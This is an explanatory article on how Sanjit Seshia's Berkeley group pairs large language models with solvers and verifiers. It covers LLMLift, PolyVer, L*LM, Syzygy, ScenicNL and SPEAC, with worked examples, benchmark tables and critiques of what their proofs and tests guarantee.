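# Sanjit Seshia's work on combining large language models with formal verification

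## How a language model and a formal checker work together

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or system meets a stated requirement in every case that the model of it covers. Sanjit Seshia, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, works on the solvers that carry out such proofs, on program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs) and on verifying systems with AI components. Since 2024 his group has combined these tools with large language models. The language model writes a program, a proof or a formal description, or answers questions about one, and other software checks or corrects the result.

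The group's main papers of this kind are listed below, with the date of each paper's first preprint and its venue if a bibliography gives one. The details come from dblp's page *Sanjit A. Seshia*, except the venue of Syzygy, which comes from Researchr's page of the same name.

- L∗LM (February 2024; NeuS 2025, a conference on neuro-symbolic systems) learns a small state machine from a text and some demonstrations.
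- ScenicNL (May 2024) turns crash reports into programs for a driving simulator.
- LLMLift (June 2024; NeurIPS 2024) translates code and proves the translation correct.
- SPEAC (June 2024; NeurIPS 2024) produces code in languages that have few examples in a model's training data.
- Syzygy (December 2024; LLM4Code 2025) translates C into Rust, along with tests.
- PolyVer (March 2025) verifies systems whose parts are in different programming languages.

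### Tests and proofs

A specification states precisely what a program must do. For a function f that should return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y, the specification needs three clauses: f(x, y) is at least x, it is at least y, and it equals one of the two. The review article *Search-based Program Synthesis* uses this specification as its running example. A tester would run the function on some pairs of numbers and check the results. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

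An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers, lists and similar data. To verify the program "if x ≤ y then y, else x", one gives the solver a formula that is true when the program's result breaks at least one clause of the specification. If x ≤ y, the result is y, which is at least x, at least y, and one of the two. If x > y, the result is x, which also meets all three clauses. No pair satisfies the formula, so the program is correct for every pair, even if the numbers have no upper limit. If the program were faulty, the solver would have found a pair that satisfies the formula, and the program would fail on that input.

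### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a candidate program that works on all the inputs collected so far, and a verifier checks it against the specification for all inputs. If the check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program fails. The learner adds it to the collection, and the next round begins. Seshia (2015), in *Synthesis, Verification, and Inductive Learning*, credits the method to a 2006 paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, including Seshia himself.

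For the larger-of-two function, with a learner that prefers short expressions, a run might go as follows.

| Round | Candidate for f(x, y) | Counterexample | Candidate's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | if x ≤ y then y, else x | none | | |

The fourth candidate, addition, gives the right answer on all three inputs collected by then, and a programmer with only those three tests would have accepted it. The learner works from at most four pairs of numbers, and any guarantee the final program has comes from the verifier.

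The same propose-and-check loop can find proofs. Suppose a program starts with i = m and j = n and, while i is above zero, subtracts 1 from i and adds 1 to j. The claim is that j ends up equal to m + n whenever m is not negative. A solver cannot check every possible number of passes one by one, so it uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. The statement "i + j = m + n, and i is not negative" works here. It holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and when the program's loop stops, i is zero, so j = m + n. Each of those three facts is a formula that a solver can settle quickly. The hard part is finding the invariant, which is a synthesis problem in which candidates are proposed and checked.

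Seshia's 2015 article, *Combining Induction, Deduction, and Structure for Verification and Synthesis*, develops this into a general approach called "verification by reduction to synthesis". Induction means generalising from examples, deduction means logical inference, and structure means a hypothesis about the form of the answer, such as "a conjunction of linear inequalities". His 2012 position paper, *Sciduction*, had already described how deductive tools generate examples for the learner and how the learner's generalisations guide those tools.

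### Other queries, other oracles

CEGIS relies mainly on one kind of query, a request for an input on which the candidate fails. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, place it in a larger family, oracle-guided inductive synthesis (OGIS). An oracle is any component that answers the learner's queries: a solver, a test run, a person. The learner has no direct access to the specification and can reach it only through an agreed list of query types. At each step it takes the whole record of queries and responses so far and produces a new query together with its current candidate. The procedure has solved the problem when the candidate is correct and no longer changes. Among the query types are these:

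- A membership query asks whether a given example is one the specification allows.
- A counterexample query asks for an example that refutes the candidate, if the oracle can find one.
- A correctness query asks whether the candidate meets the specification, and for a counterexample if it does not.
- A distinguishing-input query asks whether some other candidate also fits all the examples so far, and on which input the two differ. It helps where a full check is very expensive, as in the analysis of disguised malware.

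A "yes" to a correctness query is a proof, but when a counterexample query returns "none found", a counterexample may still exist.

Jha and Seshia also study how the choice of counterexample affects CEGIS, which may never stop if the class of candidate programs is infinite. They prove that a learner given the smallest counterexample each time can synthesise exactly the same classes of programs as one given arbitrary counterexamples. They leave open how the choice affects speed for infinite classes. For a finite class, they prove that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the "teaching dimension", roughly the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out any one program in the class.

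The 2015 framework predates today's large language models but has an obvious place for them. In the keynote abstract *Full-Stack AI-Enabled Formal Methods*, Seshia (2025) states that oracle-guided learning subsumes their use with formal methods. This seems right as a description of how the parts connect, since nothing in the definitions depends on how a component produces its output. But Jha and Seshia assume throughout that the oracle is sound, meaning that it answers every query correctly, and a language model plainly does not. How much this matters depends on the model's role.

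### The model as proposer

A language model's errors matter little if the model only proposes candidates for a sound verifier to check. The verifier accepts a candidate only if it meets the specification, so the model's errors add time but don't make an accepted candidate incorrect. If a model gets one attempt in ten right and its attempts are independent, it needs ten attempts on average, and fifty in a row will fail about once in two hundred cases. In practice, attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent because the same misreading of the problem can recur, which is a reason to return the counterexample along with the rejection.

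In *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues (2024) present LLMLift, in which a model proposes translated programs and their loop invariants and a solver checks them. The model is told only whether they pass or fail. They call the model an oracle in this role too, because the procedure queries it for candidates. *PolyVer* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the full loop between model and checker. It uses OpenAI's o1-mini to write contracts for individual procedures. A contract is a pair of statements such that if the first holds before the procedure runs, the second holds afterwards. Existing verifiers for C and Rust check each contract, and the group's own tool, UCLID5, uses the contracts to check the whole system.

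One of their examples is a C procedure that decides whether a train may pass. It grants permission if the request number is 3 or more and otherwise decides at random. The model's first contract stated that the train gets permission exactly when the request number is at least 3. The C verifier returned a counterexample in which the request number was 1 and the train got permission. The second contract, "the request number is below 3, or the train gets permission", passed the C verifier but was too weak. The system-level check then found an apparent failure in which the request number jumped from 2 to 10 during the call. The C verifier showed that the procedure could never do this, and the model added a clause stating that the request number stays the same.

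The model needed no such correction on 18 of the 22 small benchmark programs for which Chen and colleagues report the number of rounds. In those 18, the number of rounds equals the number of procedures, so every first proposal passed. The worst case was a railway controller with 10 procedures, which took 17 rounds. Generating the proposals for it took about 679 seconds of computing time, and checking them took 9. These are toy programs, as Chen and colleagues more or less concede, but the results fit the theory that mistakes lead to extra rounds.

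Their guarantee is "partial correctness", which means the answer is right if the procedure finishes, provided that the verifiers are correct and the translations between languages preserve meaning. The specification must also be right. If the larger-of-two example lacked its third clause, which requires the result to be x or y, a function that returns the larger number plus one would satisfy the remaining clauses. A solver would prove that function correct, and further checking against the same specification would never expose the mistake.

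### The model as a source of answers

*L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) deals with tasks for which nobody has written a specification yet. It aims to produce one in the form of a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a sequence of symbols, moves from state to state, and accepts the sequence if it ends in a state marked as accepting. In the main example, a robot crosses a grid with red lava tiles, blue water tiles, brown drying tiles and yellow recharging tiles. It must avoid lava, eventually recharge, and dry off before recharging if it gets wet. The correct automaton accepts "blue, brown, yellow" and rejects "blue, yellow".

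The name comes from L∗, a 1987 algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton from membership queries and from queries about whether a complete candidate is right. In L∗LM the language model answers the membership queries. No component is available that could reliably judge a complete candidate, so the version that performed best works by elimination:

1. A solver finds two of the smallest automata that fit all the labelled examples so far.
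2. The learner picks a sequence that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and asks the model whether it is a positive example.
3. The model writes out some reasoning and then answers yes, no or unsure. A grammar imposed on its output allows no other ending.
4. A yes or no becomes a new labelled example. After an "unsure" the learner adds nothing and moves on to another query.
5. When the budget of queries runs out, the learner returns the smallest automaton that fits.

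Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added the "unsure" option because models would often write that they were unsure while reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway. They also put a cache between the learner and the model. It holds the user's examples and the model's earlier answers, so the model cannot contradict either, though its answers can still be wrong.

In a preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave many wrong answers to membership queries about seven very simple formal languages, a standard benchmark. With 30 queries per language, error rates ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%, and every answer was wrong for two of the languages. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that the "unsure" option reduced errors by up to 10%, but their tables show the same counts of correct and incorrect answers with and without it, so this experiment is weak evidence for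 the option. Both models are now old, so these rates are not reliable estimates for current ones.

To correct wrong answers the system uses the demonstrations. An existing algorithm, Demonstration Informed Specification Search, scores each candidate automaton D against a demonstration ξ:

U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | D) + λ · size(D)

The first term is large if a robot pursuing task D would have been unlikely to behave as the demonstration shows. The second penalises large automata, with λ setting the weight. If the current candidate requires only that the robot reach a yellow tile, the robot's detour around the lava is surprising, because a shortcut led through it. The algorithm therefore guesses that "red, yellow" is a negative example, passes that label to the learner, and repeats the process. It selects the automaton with the lowest score.

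The main experiment used two demonstrations and the open model Mixtral-8x7B. From the demonstrations alone, without queries to the model, the search never found an automaton that scored as well as the correct one before it hit its limit. Scores improved with more queries. Many runs found the correct automaton, and others found variants that were barely distinguishable from it using the demonstrations. Even with all three rules in the prompt, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of correction from the demonstrations. The "unsure" option clearly helped here. Letting the model write a program to answer the queries did not help, and none of those runs produced an adequate automaton.

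These results come from one task in one small grid, and the guarantee is much weaker than PolyVer's. The output is always a valid automaton that agrees with the user's examples, but no component checks whether it describes the intended task, and the learner treats a wrong "yes" from the language model as fact. A later paper at ICLR 2026, *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, gives an algorithm that needs no demonstrations and stays correct when some membership answers are permanently wrong. However, it requires a valid counterexample whenever a complete candidate is wrong, so it still depends on one oracle that makes no mistakes.

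## Translating code and proving the translation correct

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a programming language made for one kind of task. TACO, for instance, turns formulas about tensors (grids of numbers with one or more dimensions) into fast code for CPUs and GPUs. Older programs that do the same arithmetic in plain loops must be rewritten to use TACO, and rewriting them by hand is slow and tends to introduce bugs. Verified lifting automates the rewriting by searching for a translation into the DSL and then proving that it gives the same output as the original on every input. LLMLift uses a language model for the search.

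### What the search has to find

The first version of the LLMLift paper, by Bhatia and colleagues, gives the example of a Java loop that adds up the numbers in a list that are below 100. The target is Spark, a system for spreading computations over many machines. Spark's "map" operator applies a function to every element of a list, and its "reduce" operator combines the elements into one value. The translation maps each number to itself if it is below 100 and to 0 otherwise, then reduces the list by addition. The list 40, 250, 7 becomes 40, 0, 7, which reduces to 47. A candidate translation like this, made only of the DSL's operators, is called a program summary.

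Because the original has a loop, the proof also needs a loop invariant. Here it is "the running total equals the summary applied to the elements read so far". The full problem is to show that

∃ PS ∈ G, ∃ Inv ∈ G_I, ∀ σ: φ(σ, (PS, Inv), S)

S is the source program, PS is the summary, and Inv is the set of invariants. G and G_I are the sets of allowed summaries and invariants, and σ is any state the program can be in. The condition φ requires the summary to return what S returns, with the invariants as the evidence. S serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the translation keeps any bugs in S.

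Earlier tools search G symbolically, and G grows very quickly. *Tenspiler* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), also from Seshia's group, describes a lifting compiler for tensor code. For one image-blending function, combining operators up to four deep gave about 200,000 expressions. Hand-designed rules, which mostly copied the order of operations from the source code, cut these to 64. Experts have to write such rules for each domain, and LLMLift is an attempt to do without the rules.

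### The LLMLift loop

Bhatia and colleagues use the language model twice for each program, with a check after each use:

1. A developer defines every DSL operator as a short Python function that gives its meaning and leaves out how any hardware carries it out.
2. The model receives these definitions and the source code, and writes a summary as a single return statement.
3. A parser rejects the summary if it contains anything except the permitted operators.
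4. If the source has loops, the model receives a second prompt with one worked example and writes an invariant for each loop. The parser checks these too.
5. Fixed rules convert the summary and invariants into the solver's language, and an SMT solver tries to prove equivalence.
6. If the proof fails, the model tries again. The new prompt lists the earlier wrong answers and asks for a different one. The budget is 50 queries for summaries and 10 for the invariants of each summary.
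7. Once a proof succeeds, another set of fixed rules converts the summary into the target language.

Python serves as an intermediate representation (IR), a language between source and target, because models are trained on so much of it. When Bhatia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate a function directly into MLX, Apple's tensor framework, the output referred to a header file that does not exist.

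One of their test programs blends two images with the formula b + a − (b × a)/255. The parser rejected several of GPT-4's answers for using Python's list comprehensions. Another answer passed the parser, but the solver rejected it. That answer computed b + a − (b × a)/(32 × b × a). With whole-number division, the last term is zero for any positive pixels, so two white pixels of value 255 would give 510 instead of 255.

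### The proof for vector addition

An appendix works through the proof for a loop that adds two lists, "base" and "active", and appends each sum to a third list, "out". The summary is the element-by-element sum of the two lists. The invariant is "i is between 0 and the length of base, and out is the sum of the first i elements of active and base". For example, if base = [3, 5] and active = [10, 20], then out is [13] when i is 1 and [13, 25] when i is 2.

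- **Start.** Before the loop, i is 0 and out is empty. The sum of the first zero elements is also empty, so the invariant holds.
- **Each pass.** Suppose the invariant holds at i = 1, so out = [13]. The next pass appends 20 + 5 and raises i to 2. Now out = [13, 25], which is the sum of the first two elements, so the invariant still holds.
- **End.** The loop stops when i is no longer below 2. The invariant limits i to at most 2, so i is exactly 2, and out is the sum of the complete lists, as the summary states.

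The solver proves the three conditions for all lists and every i at once, so the translation is correct for lists of every length.

The appendix leaves out a precondition that the proof needs, which is that the lists have equal lengths. In the operator definitions that Bhatia and colleagues give the model, adding two lists of different lengths returns an empty list. If active were [10, 20, 30], the loop would still return [13, 25], but the summary would return an empty list and the third condition would fail. Tenspiler's verification conditions can include preconditions, and two images to be blended will normally be the same size, but "every input" here has to mean every input that meets the precondition.

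### Results in four domains

Bhatia and colleagues ran LLMLift with GPT-4 on the benchmarks of three earlier symbolic tools. MetaLift is their group's general framework for verified lifting, and C2TACO is a separate tool that translates C into TACO.

| Target | LLMLift solved | Earlier tool solved | Average time, LLMLift and earlier tool | Lines of prompt, and of search code in earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
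| Spark | 44 of 45 | MetaLift, 40 | under 1 min; 3 min | 100; over 1,000 |
| Network switches | 10 of 10 | MetaLift, 10 | 2 s; 6 s | 70; 1,100 |
| TACO | 60 of 60 | C2TACO, 57 | 2 s; 41 s | 100; over 1,000 |
| Tensor operators | 23 of 23 | Tenspiler, 23 | 96 s; 115 s | 320; 1,200 |

The earlier tools already solved 130 of these 138 problems, so there was little room to improve coverage. The saving in effort matters more, though its size is unclear. The paper's introduction claims 1,000 times fewer lines of code, but the paper's figures show roughly 4 to 16 times fewer, not counting about 700 lines for the parser and the calls to the model.

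The symbolic tools did worst at scaling. C2TACO, which tries expressions in order of length, failed on three of the TACO problems even with a day for each. One raises every number in a list to the fourth power. On ten randomly generated programs with expressions of length 5 to 10, C2TACO solved none in 90 minutes, while LLMLift solved them all in under 2 seconds. Tenspiler without its hand-designed rules solved only 5 of the 23 tensor problems.

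These programs are small. The 23 tensor problems appear to be the 12 image-blending functions and 11 functions from Llama inference code that Qiu and colleagues describe, which total about 286 lines of C++. The network programs have no loops, so they need no invariants. Bhatia and colleagues also report single figures without a measure of spread, although their sampling setting makes the model's answers vary from run to run.

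They used the tensor set for several variations. When GPT-4 wrote the summary and invariants together in one answer, it solved 20 of 23. They also tried other models, and removed the worked example from the invariant prompt:

| Model | Solved with the example | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | not reported |
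| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 | not reported |

The two small open models kept using forbidden Python constructs, and their code never passed the parser. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other five models from 2024. All are far behind current models, so the table is mainly of historical interest. Even then, one newer generation of models made the worked example unnecessary.

### Later work on lifting and invariants

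LLMLift discards a wrong summary and requests another. *Guided Tensor Lifting* (Li, de Souza Magalhães and colleagues, 2025) uses even wrong answers to guide a search, on the idea that the right answer is probably close to the model's guesses even if none of them is right. Its system, STAGG, prompts GPT-4 once for ten TACO translations of a C function. It replaces the variable names with placeholders and counts how often each operator and each shape of tensor occurs. It turns the counts into probabilities, and a symbolic search tries the most likely expressions first. Using a rule of probability P adds a penalty of −log₂ P, so if four-fifths of the operators in the guesses are multiplications and one-fifth are additions, a multiplication adds 0.32 and an addition adds 2.32.

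STAGG solved 66 of 67 real-world problems, compared with 59 for C2TACO, 52 for Tenspiler and 24 for GPT-4 alone. With ten artificial problems added, it solved 76 of 77 and tried about 45 candidates per problem. A version that searched the full TACO grammar with equal probabilities solved 69 but tried about 874 candidates per problem. The model's guesses thus greatly reduced the number of candidates tried and led to seven more solutions.

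Li and colleagues did not run LLMLift. They call it "remarkably effective" but note that it depends on the model's ability to fix its own mistakes. They report that GPT-4 solved 24 of 67 problems, while LLMLift solved 60 of 60 on a similar set of TACO problems. LLMLift probably did better because its prompt defines the operators and its loop allows many more attempts. STAGG's final check is weaker than LLMLift's, because its model checker covers only inputs up to a fixed size, but stronger than C2TACO's, which consists of tests.

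Invariants are harder to find outside lifting. In LLMLift they follow a template that combines a range for the loop counter with the summary applied to the part of the input read so far. For general programs, *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reports that models produced a verified invariant at most 49% of the time. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) pairs reasoning models with the solver Z3 and, unlike LLMLift, puts the solver's counterexamples into the next prompt. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 866 problems and found that extra training and drawing several answers per problem both helped.

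### What the proof leaves to trust

A successful LLMLift proof is about formulas, not directly about the code that people run. According to *LLMs for Verified Lifting*, Metalift's own tutorial, a script first compiles the C++ source to LLVM, a lower-level language that many compilers share, and the framework works from that. To apply the proof to the running code, one has to trust this compilation, the solver, and the developer's definitions of the operators. If a definition does not match the real operator, the proof does not apply to that operator.

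The solver also relies on axioms, statements that developers write by hand and the solver accepts without proof. In the vector example, the definition of list addition works from the front of the list, while the loop adds to the end. Proving that the two agree requires induction, and solvers are poor at finding inductive proofs, so developers supply axioms. The tutorial advises beginners to start with bounded checking because the full proof needs extra axioms for each new DSL.

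A false axiom can make a false theorem provable. Qiu and colleagues print an example axiom about multiplying the first idx elements of a list by a number a. It equates the result with a one-element list, containing a times the first element, followed by the products for the remaining elements up to idx. This is true if idx is at least 1, but the printed condition also allows idx = 0, where the left side is empty and the right side has one element. The printed version is simplified and not runnable, so the tool itself may well have the correct condition. But the mistake is easy to make, and the solver would not report it.

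A bigger gap is that the proofs do not model overflow or rounding in machine arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues state that they verify all benchmarks over mathematical integers and real numbers because solvers handle floating-point numbers badly. LLMLift appears to do the same, since its tutorial defines the operators over the same unbounded integers and one of its prompts pairs a source program on 8-bit numbers with operators on plain integers.

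A translation proved correct for one number type can give wrong results with another. In Tenspiler's main example, the C++ blending function computes a + b − (a × b)/255, and C++ widens 8-bit numbers before multiplying them. Two pixels of value 200 therefore give 400 − 156 = 244. The generated NumPy code uses the same formula, but if its arrays hold 8-bit numbers, as image arrays usually do, NumPy keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256. The product 40,000 becomes 64, which rounds down to 0 when divided by 255, and the sum 400 becomes 144, so the result is 144. The NumPy code is correct with wider integers, so a user has to know which number type the proof assumed.

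*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes proofs about compiler transformations and the proof checker Lean verifies them. The proofs can cover machine integers of one specific bit width or of every bit width. However, Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops, which is a limitation for lifting because lifting centers on loops.

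The last step, translating the summary into the target language, comes after the proof. The PyTorch rules printed by Qiu and colleagues turn division into torch.divide, which by default returns a fraction even for whole numbers. For the two pixels above, it would give about 243.1 instead of 244. Such rules can be wrong, though it is reasonable to leave them unproved because they are short and easy to inspect. *ForTress* (2026), on translating Fortran to Python, audits its reusable translation rules and produces either a checked proof that a rule preserves meaning or a checked counterexample.

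Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The source code must only compute a result from its inputs, without side effects, and it cannot use pointers or objects. The verifier returns only yes or no, so its output doesn't show whether the summary is wrong, the invariant is wrong, or the solver could not finish a valid proof. The researchers suggest returning counterexamples to the model and testing summaries before using queries on invariants.

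### Syzygy: pointers, with tests in place of proofs

The ban on pointers excludes most large C programs. Translating C into Rust is attractive because safe Rust rules out the memory errors behind many security holes, but pointers are the hard part of the translation. A C argument of type "int*" may point to one number or to an array, may be null, and may refer to the same memory as another argument. Rust requires the programmer to state which of these apply.

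*Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a project Seshia supervised with Koushik Sen, gets this information by running the C program. The tool splits the program into functions and other small units and starts with those that depend on no others. While the C program runs on test inputs, the tool records the arguments and results of every function, along with array sizes, null pointers and shared memory. A language model then writes several Rust versions of each function, and the Rust compiler discards those that do not compile or that use unsafe features.

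The tests need translating too, since a C array may have become a Rust vector or string. The model also writes code that converts the recorded C arguments and results into Rust values, and a test that compares the outcomes. Functions that pass are added to the Rust program, and the rest go back to the model with the differences.

The main trial was a translation of Zopfli, a Google compression library with over 3,000 lines and 98 functions, from C to Rust. It used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, took about 15 hours and cost about $2,500. People did part of the work by hand, writing the Rust versions of the C data structures and repairing one macro, a piece of shorthand code, that a model had translated wrongly.

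Shetty and colleagues then ran one million random inputs through both versions and compared the compression ratios. The inputs exercised 95% of the lines of the C code and 83% of its branches. Some made the Rust program crash because of a bug in one function that the 26 inputs used during translation had not exposed. The model fixed the bug with a small change, and the program then passed the whole suite. With compiler optimisation on, it ran up to 3.67 times slower than the original.

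Bhatia and colleagues had written six months earlier that test-based translation is "risky to deploy in practice", and Syzygy's own experiments partly support this. A cheaper translation using GPT-4o passed every intermediate test but still crashed on some long inputs. Tests were nevertheless far better than compilation alone. When they were left out, the resulting translation compiled but crashed on the input "Hello, World". The compiler's memory-safety check covers every input, since safe Rust stops with an error where C might overwrite memory, but the tests show that the translation agrees with the C program only on the inputs tried.

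Some newer tools try to prove part of such a translation correct. *IRONPROOF* (2026) translates COBOL into Python using fixed rules, SMT checking and corrections by a language model, and it tries to prove that the computational core of each translated program is equivalent to that of the original.

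## Turning crash reports and other plain text into formal programs

In verified lifting, the source program serves as the specification, so a solver can check a translation against it. A solver cannot do this with a crash report or a textbook exercise, because neither is written in a formal language. Software can check whether a program written from such a text is well formed and runs, but a person has to judge whether it describes the same events as the text.

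### Scenic

Scenic is a programming language for describing the surroundings of a car, robot or aircraft in a simulator. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, present it as a way to produce training and test data for machine-learning systems. If a tester places a dozen cars purely at random, some will face sideways and some will overlap. A Scenic program states what must hold in the scene and leaves the rest to chance. It defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one of them. These lines put one car ahead of another:

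```
SPEED = Range(7, 10)
ego = new Car
other = new Car at ego offset by Range(-2, 2) @ Range(10, 20),
    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=SPEED)
```

The "ego" car is the one whose viewpoint the scene follows, usually the car under test. The other car starts 10 to 20 metres ahead of it, up to 2 metres to either side, and follows its lane at 7 to 10 metres per second. The program doesn't specify the ego car's position, so by default Scenic places it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic there. Each run produces a different scene. To test the other car at twice the speed, one changes the first line to Range(14, 20) and runs the program again.

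This suits crash reports, which often leave out speeds and distances. Language models have difficulty writing Scenic because their training data contains few examples of it. *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 30 Scenic programs were public at the time.

### From a police form to a simulated crash

California requires companies that run autonomous vehicles to report every crash to its Department of Motor Vehicles. Elmaaroufi and colleagues collected over 500 of these reports, covering five years, and built ScenicNL to turn them into Scenic programs. They presented the system at COLM 2024, a conference on language models. Their main example is a collision between a cyclist and a stopped car owned by the company Cruise at the corner of Clay and Kearny Streets.

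1. Text-recognition software extracts the weather, the damage and the account of events from the PDF.
2. A language model plays three crash-reconstruction experts, who each list the relevant objects and then settle on one list. One "expert" includes the car's right rear fender and another includes the intersection. The final list has only the car and the cyclist, because the fender is part of the car and a later question covers the road.
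3. The model lists what the report leaves out. Here that includes the weather, the time of day, the layout of the intersection, and what the car and the cyclist did before the collision.
4. The experts fill these gaps, using a probability distribution where the answer is uncertain. The cyclist's speed becomes Normal(10, 1), a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.
5. More prompts choose the closest available map, vehicles and behaviours. The maps and vehicles come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.
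6. The model writes the code in parts: constants, behaviours, then positions. Constrained decoding restricts what it can write at some points, so that it can only name a town that CARLA has, for example. The prompts also include similar programs from a database.
7. The Scenic compiler checks each part, and the model receives any error message and tries again. In a different crash, the model wrote the name of a truck without quotation marks. The compiler reported an undefined name, and the model added the quotation marks.
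8. The system joins the parts and runs the program in CARLA. Errors at this stage also go back to the model.

None of these checks would catch a bad guess about the crash. Speeds in Scenic's driving programs are in metres per second, so the cyclist's average of 10 is 36 km/h, which is fast for a city cyclist. The compiler would also accept 4. The model also moves the collision from its real street corner to whichever CARLA town it picks as most similar.

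### What ScenicNL's scores measure

Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared ScenicNL with simpler prompting methods. People who knew Scenic rated programs from 1 to 5 on accuracy (whether the program contains what the report describes), relevance (whether it leaves out everything else) and expressiveness (how fully it uses Scenic's features). The overall score is the average of the three.

| Method | Correct syntax | Accuracy | Overall score | Seconds per program |
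|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Fixed examples in the prompt | 11% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 1% | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Constrained decoding | 26% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| ScenicNL | 90% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 110 |

The programs in the third row, written with retrieved examples, almost never compiled, yet their accuracy score was only 0.2 below ScenicNL's. Getting the syntax right is therefore largely separate from describing the crash faithfully, and ScenicNL's big gain is in syntax.

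The simpler methods had no feedback from the compiler, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the jump from 26% to 90% came from letting the model correct its errors. The human ratings covered only part of the output, and only the "easy" reports, which have a single moving road user. Most medium reports needed places that CARLA's maps lack, such as parking lots. The hard ones needed manoeuvres such as overtaking, which Scenic doesn't provide ready-made. The language models were versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, so the rates are out of date.

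### SPEAC: letting the model write Python

UCLID5, the group's verification language, is harder for language models to write than Scenic. A UCLID5 program describes a system by its variables, their starting values and a rule for moving from one state to the next, so that a solver can check whether the system has a stated property. UCLID5 has hundreds of example programs, more than Scenic had, but unlike Scenic it doesn't look like Python. In *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code*, Mora, Wong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for UCLID5 programs 660 times, and none of the answers parsed.

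They then asked for Python code that used a nonexistent "FormalVerificationLibrary". The answers were much more consistent. Many defined a class with one method for the step from each state to the next, which is close to how UCLID5 works. The researchers based a small language on this style of Python and wrote a translator from it to UCLID5. They called the approach SPEAC, short for "synthetic programming elicitation and compilation". LLMLift also has the model write Python, for much the same reason.

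The model's code usually breaks some of the small language's rules, and SPEAC repairs it in four steps:

1. It removes everything that the small language doesn't allow and leaves holes, written "??".
2. It turns the remaining code into logical statements about types. If a program declares x as a 32-bit vector and later sets x = 0, one statement makes x a bit vector and another makes it an integer. Both cannot be true. A solver finds the largest set of statements that can all be true together, and SPEAC makes a hole wherever a discarded statement came from.
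3. It fills what holes it can from the solver's answer. If the solver discarded the bit-vector statement, x has to be an integer, so SPEAC changes the declaration to match.
4. It sends any remaining holes back to the language model, and the process repeats, with at most five calls to the model.

If every statement has the same weight and each part of the program produces exactly one statement, the solver removes the smallest possible number of parts. In practice, SPEAC weights some statements more heavily to limit the changes to small details of the code, so the solver is no longer guaranteed to remove the fewest parts.

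The test set was 33 exercises and examples from three textbooks. One of the researchers graded every program that parsed on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means fully correct and 4 means correct except for a few minor errors.

| Method | Model | Parsed (of 33) | Graded 4 or 5 | Graded 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAC | GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | 19 | 11 |
| SPEAC | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 14 | 9 |
| Three examples in the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 4 | 1 |
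| Fine-tuning on 317 UCLID5 tests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Five rounds of compiler feedback | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker model produced more programs that parsed but fewer that were correct. The last row also matters for ScenicNL because it shows that error messages do little to help a model that is barely proficient in the language.

A program graded 4 can still have a serious fault. Mora and colleagues' worked example is a traffic light at a pedestrian crossing. The light should stay red for 60 seconds, turn green, and later turn yellow when a pedestrian comes. The generated program passes every compiler check, and they describe it as having only minor errors. But they point out that it treats the pedestrian as part of the light's own state, when the pedestrian should be an external input.

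The printed code appears to contain a worse mistake, which they don't mention. At every step while the light is red, the program sets its counter to 0 and then checks whether the counter is below 60. It always is, so the program adds 1 and stays in the red state. The counter never gets past 1, so the light never turns green or yellow. That is the only reason a solver could prove that this light never turns yellow too early.

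### Text-to-Scenic systems in 2025 and 2026

Later studies of Scenic tried harder to measure whether a program matches its description. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, point out that a file containing only comments counts as correct Scenic. They tested 13 models on 30 descriptions and had 11 automotive researchers rate the results from five of the models. GPT-4o came first with 52.8 out of 100, while the human-written reference programs scored 93.8. Scores fell steeply as the scenes became more complex.

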